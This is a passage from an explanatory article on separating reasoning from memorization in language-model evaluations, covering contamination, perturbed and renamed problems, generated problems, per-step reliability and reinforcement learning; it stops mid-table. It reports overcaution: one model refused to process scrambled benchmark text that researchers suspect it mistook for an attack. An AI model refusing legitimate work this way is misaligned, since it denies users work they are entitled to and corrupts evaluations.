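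Testing a model on private questions, or on questions written after its knowledge cutoff, rules out most exact copies in the training data, but the model may still have seen older problems that are solved by the same idea. Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest. To be completely certain, researchers have to control the training data, as they do when they train models only on old text.

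If these checks find nothing on a closed model, the evaluator can report that there was no sign of memorized copies, but not that the questions were new to the model. The developer could provide better evidence by searching its own data with embeddings and publishing how many semantic duplicates it found for each benchmark. Without that, the evaluator can at least report results on a second, more obscure benchmark from the same field, provided the model scores well above chance on it. If a new model improves greatly on the famous benchmark but not on the obscure one, the gain is probably shallow. Contamination would mean that the score on the famous benchmark overstates the model's ability by an unknown amount, though the model could still have that ability.

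## Altering familiar problems to separate reasoning from recall

An evaluator who can't inspect a model's training data can alter a familiar problem, aiming to keep it equally hard while removing any help from memory. If the model then does worse, it may have relied on having seen the original. Suppose a model has memorized the answer to this problem: "Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many pens are left?"

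| What changes | Altered version | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The original | 19 |
| Names and numbers | Tomas buys 7 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 9 | 47 |
| An irrelevant clause | The original, plus "3 of the boxes are blue" | 19 |
| The rule | The original, with every number in base 9 | 21 |

Changing the numbers in a problem catches a model that recites the old answer. Adding a clause with an irrelevant number leaves the answer at 19, so reciting still works, but it catches a model that has learned to use every number in a problem, as school problems usually require. Neither change affects the method, so a model can pass by interpolating between the many similar problems in its training data. Changing the rule is a harder test because the usual method now gives a wrong answer. In base 9, the correct answer is "21" (two nines plus one, or nineteen), and a model that answers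 "19" has used base 10 by default.

### Rewrites that keep the method

The best-known early tests used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems made to match it. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text, as we would expect if GSM8K problems had leaked into their training data. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop.

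The same year, Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates so that a program can fill in new names and numbers. Its most quoted result is that adding a single clause that seemed relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65%, as reported in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026).

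In August 2026 Golsefid reported a retest on the same 100 problems, using four models that were already old by then. In this table, the scores for altered problems give more weight to heavier rewrites.

| Model | Unaltered | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 68.3% |
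| phi4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 72.9% |

Of the four models, only GPT-4o mini became much less accurate when problems included irrelevant sentences. Phi4-mini, the weakest, lost no accuracy, so even modest models do not all have the weakness that GSM-Symbolic found. Golsefid also gave the models questions that rest on an impossible premise. The three larger models pointed out the impossibility only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated a number. They seem to have used a familiar procedure without checking whether it applied, but they may just have been following the instructions, which asked for a numerical answer.

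In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) more heavily disguised problems from AIME, the American mathematics contest. They reversed the words, wove two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid, and told the model how to undo the change. Averaged over 13 such disguises, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two smaller open models. The limit of 32,000 tokens per answer may explain part of the open models' loss, since a model that ran out of space while decoding the problem got no credit.

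Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because the model refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to mistake the scrambling for an attack. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the model reasoned about as badly as the small open models.

A bigger limitation of these disguises as tests of memory is that once a model has decoded the text, it has the original problem and can recall the answer. Golsefid's rewordings also leave the right answer unchanged. A model that passes such tests can understand the problem despite the noise, but its answer may still come from memory. Only changes that alter the right answer, such as new numbers, prevent a model from passing by recalling the old one.

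A failure under noise is equally hard to attribute to memorization. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 percentage points with its thinking mode on, a larger drop than with it off. Typos break words into unusual tokens, so the model may have misread the question. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of single competition problems that recent models had trouble with, including one where GPT-5.2's score fell from 100% to 60% after a rephrasing. These examples show that wording can still affect a strong model's performance, but they don't show how often it does, because the researchers selected them.

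### Testing whether a gap is real

Each altered problem has an original, so an evaluator can compare the results pair by pair. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 200 problems and one variant of each, and solves 184 of the originals (92%) and 168 of the variants (84%).

| | Variant solved | Variant failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 160 | 24 |
| Original failed | 8 | 8 |

Pairs with the same result on both versions carry no information about the difference. If the alteration had no effect, each of the other 32 pairs would be as likely to favor the variant as the original, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

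χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (24 − 8)²/(24 + 8) = 256/32 = 8,

where b is the number of pairs solved only in the original version and c the number solved only in the variant. An even coin would produce a value this large about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). The gap of 8 percentage points is therefore unlikely to be luck, although its true size could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 points.

The test doesn't show what causes the gap. The model may have memorized some originals, or the variants may involve harder arithmetic or clumsier wording. Nor did the model necessarily memorize all the originals in the 24 pairs where it solved only the original. It solved only the variant in 8 other pairs, so its results vary for reasons other than memory. If that variation favors the original as often as the variant, it explains about 8 of the 24. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which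 would be false if the evaluator had made ten variants of each of 20 problems.

When a model does worse on altered versions of familiar problems, the evaluator can run a control by making the same kind of alteration to problems written so recently that the model can't have seen them. Suppose accuracy drops by 8 points on the familiar problems and by 6 on the new ones, from 92% to 86%. Then the alteration itself accounts for about 6 of the 8 points, and familiarity with the originals explains only about 2. Studies of altered problems rarely include this control.

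### Errors that lean toward the familiar answer

Wu and colleagues turned rule changes into a general method in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), testing models on altered versions of 11 familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models of the time solved some of the altered versions but consistently did worse than on the originals.

The wrong answers can be more informative than the score. In the base-9 pen problem, a model that answers "19" has defaulted to base 10, while one that answers "20" may have just miscalculated. More generally, McCoy and colleagues found in *Embers of Autoregression* that models made more errors when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was equally easy.

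A model's bias toward likely text can outweigh correct reasoning. Suppose a model is decoding a cipher and the right answer is a rare word. Its decoding favors the rare word over a common one by 3 to 1, but the common word appears 100 times as often in ordinary text. The combined odds favor the common word by about 33 to 1, so the model gets the answer wrong. If more careful decoding favored the rare word by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would favor the rare word by 100 to 1. This would explain why long reasoning reduces such errors without always eliminating them.

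Language offers a similar test because sentences with the same grammar can differ in meaning. In "She painted the door red", the door becomes red, but in "She ate the fish raw", the fish was already raw. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on constructions like these and found that performance fell by more than 40%, even for OpenAI's o1.

### Planning with meaningless names

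Blocksworld is a classic planning task in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes Mystery Blocksworld as the same task with unrelated names for the actions, such as "attack," "succumb" and "overcome." The model has to work out what each action does from its stated conditions and effects. Renaming is an unusually clean alteration because the shortest solution stays the same length and an ordinary planning program does exactly as well as before.

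Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took the same 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced the names in them with meaningless tokens in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 27 of the problems with the normal names, 19 with half the names replaced, and 16 with all of them replaced. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the loss of meaning. But they counted a plan as a failure if it contained a malformed action or a name that wasn't in the renamed problem, so some of the drop may come from the model miscopying the tokens.

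The totals also leave the strength of this evidence unclear. If the model solved the original version of every problem it solved after renaming, McNemar's statistic is 11 and p is about 0.001. If it solved 13 problems only after renaming, the most the totals allow, the statistic is 3.3 and p is about 0.07. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each pair.

Reasoning models have since done far better on harder problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new planning tasks of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks, and replaced all the names with random strings. A later version of the study added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

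| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The best conventional planner, limited to 30 minutes per task, solved 234 tasks with either set of names. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise found that Gemini 3 Pro's performance stayed high on disguised planning problems.

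Random names don't make a problem wholly unfamiliar. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly recognized four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. If its high score depended on recognition, random names should have hurt it more on the four kinds it never recognized, but it solved 7 fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the recognized kinds and from 141 to 134 on the others. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain its success. The original names did help, since with random names the model needed many more reasoning tokens and sometimes hit its limit.

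### Chess positions that nobody has played

Besides renaming a familiar problem to disguise it, an evaluator can use chess, keeping the rules the same while changing how much earlier play covers the position. Pleiss and colleagues used 500 familiar openings, 500 positions from random play and 500 boards with scattered pieces. Each opening had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The random-play positions came after ten random moves by each side, and the researchers discarded any that were in the database. The scattered boards held the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side. This table shows the share of illegal moves in the answers from OpenAI's models. The models gave these answers in September and October 2025, writing each move as its start and end squares.

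| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Without much reasoning, newer models improved mostly in familiar positions. Pleiss and colleagues also measured centipawn loss, the amount a move worsens the player's position in hundredths of a pawn. They scored illegal moves as 1,000. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in familiar positions, 11% after random moves and 6% with scattered pieces.

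They also argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memory, because when GPT-5 reasoned more, its average loss in scattered positions went from 16 to 25 times its loss in familiar ones. This ratio is misleading because the loss in familiar positions was already close to zero. More reasoning reduced it from about 51 centipawns to 12, and reduced the loss in scattered positions from about 846 to 299. Reasoning also eliminated illegal moves after random play and removed about four fifths of them in scattered positions, which is hard to explain if it only helps a model remember.

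Another problem with the scattered positions is that the player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, because the researchers placed the pieces at random. A player in check must deal with it at once, so most moves that would otherwise be allowed are illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the scattered positions with check and 0.9% of those without, so positions with check account for about 97% of its illegal moves. For models with little or no reasoning, unfamiliarity still mattered after the researchers excluded these positions. GPT-4o's illegal-move rate, for example, rose from 32.7% in positions reached by random moves to 51.7% in those with scattered pieces.

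The March 2026 result for Claude Opus 4.6 also depends on the setup, because the researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. In 40% of the scattered positions, the model began reasoning in its answer even with extended thinking off and hit the limit, which usually counted as an illegal move. Leaving those answers out lowers its illegal-move rate from 72.0% to 54.3%. The chess study is good evidence that models depend on familiar positions when they answer quickly, but much weaker evidence that they do when given time to reason.

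### Physics with different laws

The most demanding of these tests require a model to work out the altered rule. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) describes three worlds through 10 to 12 everyday observations each, without stating their laws. In the first, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration, so a pushed block moves at full speed at once and stops when the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because up is its natural direction. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second.

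Each run had four stages. The model proposed rules that explained the observations, rewrote them so that someone else could apply them, used them to make predictions about new situations, and then reviewed its own work for errors. Every stage took place in a new session that received only the final text of earlier stages. To pass, a run had to succeed at each of the first three stages. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be concise and well organized.

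| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

These totals understate how well the models reasoned about the F = mv world. All three of GPT-5.5's failures were for poorly organized rules, and if good organization had not been required, 9 of the 15 runs would have passed. Gemini seems to have had more trouble stating the rules than using them. All its predictions were correct in three of its four failed runs, and none of the 45 numerical predictions by the three models used the ordinary law, although Zhang writes that Gemini fell back on ordinary physics in all four.

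Some of the failures in Aristotle's world were also about wording. Zhang banned modern terms such as "density" and failed a model for using one, even to reject it, or for expressing the same idea in other words. Claude failed one run partly for calling some bodies "denser" and for promising not to bring in the standard answer about falling feathers. In another failed run, Claude predicted how a feather would fall in an airless chamber. The expected answer was that no such chamber can exist, because Aristotle held that a vacuum is impossible. That answer would be hard to guess from everyday observations.

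Decay World provides the best evidence that training interfered with reasoning. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size, usually because the model had assumed that it was the energy that decayed. For example, if a spring swings 10 centimeters to each side and the swing loses 1% per second, it shrinks to 10 × 0.99^100, or about 3.7 centimeters, after 100 seconds. The swing would still be about 6 centimeters if the energy lost 1% per second instead, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing. The models' errors thus tended toward the familiar law, as one would expect from McCoy and colleagues' work.

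But Decay World may not be fully consistent. Zhang keeps the rest of ordinary mechanics, and under ordinary gravity an orbit whose radius shrinks by 1% has a period that shrinks by about 1.5%, so the two can't both lose 1%. The size of a 1% drop in temperature also depends on the scale, since 80 degrees Celsius is 353 kelvins. A model that turned to standard physics may sometimes have been responding to a real conflict in the rules.

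The study is also small, with five runs per model in each world, and its main results include no matching test on ordinary physics. A run can fail on any one of many criteria, and without that test nobody knows how often these models would pass all of them under familiar laws. Claude and GPT models served as judges, but they disagreed so often in every world that a person had to review the disputed cases. The GPT judge agreed with that person on 14 of 17 disputes in Aristotle's world but only 2 of 12 in the F = mv world.

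Results were more consistent at the review stage, where the model reported finding no errors in 22 of the 30 runs that had an error in the first three stages. These figures come from models of mid-2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released much stronger models since, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones.

### Other explanations for a gap

Altered problems are often harder or more ambiguous than they look, as the positions with check and Decay World show. To reduce this risk, evaluators can run a conventional program on both versions, as Corrêa and colleagues did, or ask people to solve the variants and report anything unclear. They can also confirm that the model understood the new rule by asking it a simple question, such as what number follows 8 in base 9.

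People also do worse on unfamiliar versions. Most adults would be slow and error-prone in base 9 even if they understood it perfectly, so a drop in a model's performance doesn't prove that it lacks the rule. Pleiss and colleagues argue that illegal chess moves are an exception, citing an experiment in which people looked for checks on boards that showed the pieces as unfamiliar letters. The players became slower, but both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time. That task was much simpler than choosing a move on a crowded board from a line of text, and nobody has tested people on the scattered positions. The experiment suggests that a fair comparison would give people and models as much time as they want and check whether the errors disappear.

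The hardest objection to answer is that developers can train on the variants, just as they could on a million made-up ciphers. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) shows how well a model can perform through practice alone. Tang trained a 25-million-parameter model only on chess positions and their best moves, including 13.3 million puzzle positions. On puzzles it had not trained on, the model found a correct move in 81.7% of positions. ChessGPT, which is over 100 times as large and had trained on chess games and writing about chess, did so in 27.9%.

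The small model's skill seems to depend on the kind of position it was trained on. A second version, trained on positions from full games between chess programs, found a correct move in only 2.2% of the puzzle positions and made a legal move in 28.3%. Tang attributes the difference mainly to the type of position, but the second version was also trained on about 1/240 as many positions, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

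The shrinking gaps from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore come from better reasoning, more practice on renamed problems, or both. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement to specific training on problems that require reasoning. To separate reasoning from practice, an evaluator can invent a new kind of alteration for each test and keep it private until the model has answered. If the model handles renamed actions, which developers have known about for years, but fails on a new disguise that is no harder for people or planning programs, practice is the likelier explanation. If it does equally well on both, practice could explain the result only if the developers had anticipated the new disguise.

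## Generating fresh problems at a controlled distance from training

An evaluator who needs more than a few variants of known problems can write a procedural generator, a program that produces new problems on demand. It starts from a template with blanks or from a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions out of parts. Parameters fill the blanks and set the difficulty, and a checker calculates the right answer.

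*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses 40 generators of mathematics problems. In one simple example, the task is to count the paths from the bottom left of a 4-by-4 grid to the top right, moving only right or up and avoiding blocked cells. The parameters are the size of the grid and the choice of blocked cells. A checker can compute the answer cell by cell, because the number of ways to reach an open cell is the sum of the numbers for the cell on its left and the cell below it. The answer is 20 with no cells blocked and 1 in the benchmark's own example, which blocks four cells.

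Fresh problems prevent a model from retrieving memorized answers only if the generator can produce a great many. A 4-by-4 grid with four blocked cells has 1,001 versions, few enough for a developer to train on them all. A 10-by-10 grid with 20 blocked cells has about 3 × 10^20, so a newly generated one is almost certainly not in the training data. But counting paths is a textbook exercise, so a model can still interpolate from similar problems. To test for more than interpolation, an evaluator has to know which problems the model was trained on and make the test problems differ from them in a chosen way.

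### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

Sun and colleagues controlled how far test problems were from training problems by generating matched training and test sets. They based their three kinds of generalization on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity.

| Kind of generalization | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory (a harder instance) | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | The same for a 12-sided polygon |
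| Compositional (combined skills) | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961; separately, solve a cubic equation | Find the highest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transformative (a new way of thinking) | Count the five-letter strings available from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter strings available from n − 1 copies each of three letters |

The compositional problem becomes easy once the two expressions are factored into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), which share the factor x² + 1. For the transformative problem, the training method of listing cases by the number of c's becomes unwieldy. It is much quicker to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times, leaving 3ⁿ − 3.

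The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that was modest by 2025 standards. For each setting, Sun and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems, with no further training on worked solutions. Training on the two easiest levels of a logic puzzle raised accuracy at those levels from 30% to 91%, and the model reached 83% on harder levels. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 percentage points on the levels used in training and by 8 on harder ones. For highest common factors, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% whether training covered the first two levels or the first four.

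Training on separate skills helped much less with problems that combined them. Accuracy on one skill, rotating polygons, rose from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on combined problems typically rose by less than 6 points. In a follow-up experiment, the reported gains were 7.5 to 15 points for closely related skills. These gains are hard to reconcile with the smaller figure, so it is safest to conclude that the model learned to combine skills a little.

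Accuracy often stayed at 0% on problems that needed a new method. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came on test problems simple enough for the old method to work. In a matrix task, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it from 70% to about 40% on problems that needed a different method. This is the most informative of the three results because the model could solve most of those problems before training. Training seems to have led it to apply one method everywhere.

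The zeros are weaker evidence, because the test problems may be harder. One is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which can be done with the substitution x = t − 2/t. A model that has never learned this trick will fail even if it readily gives up methods that aren't working. The results also come from short training runs on small models, so we can infer little from them about what reinforcement learning can do at the scale of a leading lab.

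### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025 without extra training. The models' scores started near 100% on the easiest levels and fell toward zero on the hardest. The drop could be due to either difficulty or unfamiliarity.

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar data at each level of difficulty. They tested 28 models with their framework, Scylla, which covers 20 tasks across five levels. The gap in scores widened with difficulty and then narrowed, peaking at harder levels for larger models. They call the peak the critical complexity and interpret it as the upper limit of a model's ability to generalize.

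Part of this pattern would appear in any test. On very easy problems a model solves both sets, and on very hard ones it solves neither, so the gap has to be small at both ends. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the scores are high. An evaluator who compares two models at a single difficulty level may also favor the weaker one, whose gap may be smaller only because it fails on both sets.

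Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, measured how far each test problem lies from the training data, whereas Scylla sorts data into familiar and unfamiliar. Their grammar builds short programs from one input, x, using the four arithmetic operations and five functions, including sine and square root. They listed every valid program with up to six operations, about 7 million in all, and trained small models from scratch on a million of them at a time. In each problem, the model is given 1,000 inputs with their outputs and has to write a program that produces those outputs.

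The researchers measured structural distance by comparing fragments of the programs' code, and behavioral distance by comparing the shapes of the curves the programs draw. The programs x × (x + x) and x × x + x × x draw the same curve with different code, so their behavioral distance is zero but their structural distance is above zero. For each measure, the researchers trained models on programs from the central 80% of the space and tested them on new programs from inside and outside that region.

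| Test programs lie outside the training region in | Solved at first attempt, inside | Solved at first attempt, outside |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The models did as well on unfamiliar curves as on familiar ones, but did worse when the solution needed unfamiliar code. The unfamiliar problems they solved also tended to be closer to a training example than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues conclude that such models mostly interpolate, and suggest that leading models score above 90% on coding benchmarks because their training sets are so large that few problems are far from any example.

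That explanation fits the evidence on semantic duplicates, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The models had at most eight layers, wrote their answers without any reasoning, and failed most problems even inside the training region. Programs with unusual structure may also be harder to find, whatever the training data. Training a model on both regions would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty. In the study's firmest finding, a model trained on programs with varied behavior solved 30.5% of new problems of that kind but only about 10% of other kinds, while one trained on programs varied in both respects solved about 19% of each.

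### When a long problem is only long

The easiest way to make a generated problem harder is to make it longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles. They tested reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Accuracy on every puzzle fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills. Their results started the best-known dispute over what such a failure means.

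One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg is available for temporary storage. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its slips are independent, it completes all of them with probability

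p^1023 = 0.999^1023 ≈ 0.36

when p is 99.9%. The model knows the rule and almost never breaks it, yet it fails nearly two thirds of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that has learned the rule can still collapse on long puzzles, because its chance of finishing without an error shrinks with each step. The same arithmetic makes small improvements in per-step reliability look like jumps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the per-step reliability. For a 50% success rate, that is about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%.

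A constant error rate per move does not explain all of the Apple study's results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which suggests it got at least 99% of moves right, and probably closer to 99.9%. At 99.9%, it should have solved about three quarters of the eight-disk puzzles, but nearly all the eight-disk solutions in its reasoning were wrong. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the fiftieth move with twelve. A model with a constant error rate should get about equally far, on average, in both puzzles.

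*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) offers another explanation, that models stop writing out a long list of moves once the pattern is clear. Some replies included explicit statements of this. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, although the number of trials was small. The models could therefore produce the algorithm, but they may have recalled it from training, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

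Lawsen also found a plain error in the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, but Shojaee and colleagues still counted the models' failures on these versions. However, the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves. Occasional slips can't easily account for that, because a model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of this puzzle with three or more pairs. It also requires more searching than the Tower of Hanoi, where the next move follows from a simple rule. Under either explanation, failure on this short puzzle is better evidence of poor generalization than failure on the long Tower of Hanoi.

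### Measuring accuracy one step at a time

An evaluator can find out why a model fails on long problems by scoring each step separately. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as how often the model makes the right update from the previous state, even if that state was already wrong.

| What the evaluator finds | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Step accuracy is the same at every puzzle size, and success on whole puzzles is close to pⁿ for n steps | The model has the rule and sometimes slips |
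| Step accuracy drops on larger puzzles, even from a correct position | The model's method works only for sizes like those it has practiced |
| Step accuracy falls during a run but recovers once the evaluator corrects the earlier answers | The model's own mistakes are leading it astray |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test on the Tower of Hanoi. Each model was given the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for only the next move. Error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so the models could apply the rule at every size tested.

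The researchers then removed the remaining errors by voting. For each move, their software sampled answers from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, until one answer led every other by three votes. If each sample is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that a wrong answer wins is about (0.001/0.999)³, or one in a billion. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The prompt contained the strategy, so this result shows that the model could follow a rule reliably but doesn't show whether it could discover one.

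The third pattern in the table also occurs. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the model gets a list of words, each with a number, and keeps a running total of the numbers as words arrive. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was almost perfect on the first word but had a less than 50% chance of processing 15 words without a mistake. When the researchers inserted false totals into the conversation, models made more errors afterward, and larger models were no more resistant. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem.

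Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. In September 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would need 99.99% accuracy on each step and Gemini 99.81%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy would produce an 18-fold difference in length. An evaluator who sees a new model handle much longer problems should therefore check its step accuracy before concluding that it has learned a new method.

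### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reliability is also central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more consistently. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

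Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, across several families of open models, models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but base models caught up and overtook them as attempts increased. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On a mathematics contest, the base model could also solve nearly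 every problem the trained model could. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The result is therefore well supported for the models and training runs they studied, but they leave open whether much longer training would change it.

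The meaning of the result depends partly on the length of the problems. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. The model solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so under pass@k with a large k, the problem already counts as within its ability. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model solves the problem 35% of the time, but by this measure it has gained no new ability. On a problem with 100 such steps, the base model would need about 10^30 attempts, while a model that is 99% reliable per step succeeds 37% of the time. Making single steps more reliable can therefore put whole problems within reach for the first time, and tests on short problems won't show this.

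Generated tasks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can control which skills the model has practiced. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues had models transform strings of letters, and report that reinforcement learning taught the models to combine transformations they already knew. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* goes further by controlling all the pretraining data. A model first learned simple rules for rewriting symbols, then received rewards only for correct final answers. It then solved new problems that the model from before the reward training rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

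*Select and Improve* (2026) used tasks that chain together calculations in modular-style arithmetic, with each result feeding into the next. When the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. When the data included only the separate calculations, reinforcement learning on the longer chains produced no improvement. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because a model needs to succeed occasionally before rewards can strengthen anything, and some models already combine skills by chance while others don't.

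A model that solves longer chains may have learned to combine skills, or only to keep going for longer. Park, Kaur and Arora address this ambiguity in *How does RL induce skill composition?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They track success separately for each shape of expression to distinguish new arrangements of operations from longer expressions.

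These studies contradict the claim that reinforcement learning never adds abilities, but they are consistent with OMEGA's finding that it adds little when a small model gets brief practice on separate skills. A leading lab's training data contain a great many examples that combine skills, so we can probably infer little about that lab's models from the case in which reinforcement learning produced no improvement.

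### Finding hidden rules by experiment

All the tests so far either state the rules or use methods that people already know. A generator can instead hide the rules and let the model run experiments to find them. In June 2026 ARIA, a British research-funding agency, described such a test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*. The test used five virtual worlds, loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causality, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. Each world had three to six fictitious instruments for acting on things or measuring them.

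The models worked inside a harness, the software that passes them observations and carries out their actions. The harness divided the work into separate roles for proposing hypotheses, choosing the next experiment and running it. The system had up to 24 hours per run to submit a theory. The table shows the number of rules in the best of three runs.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
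| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
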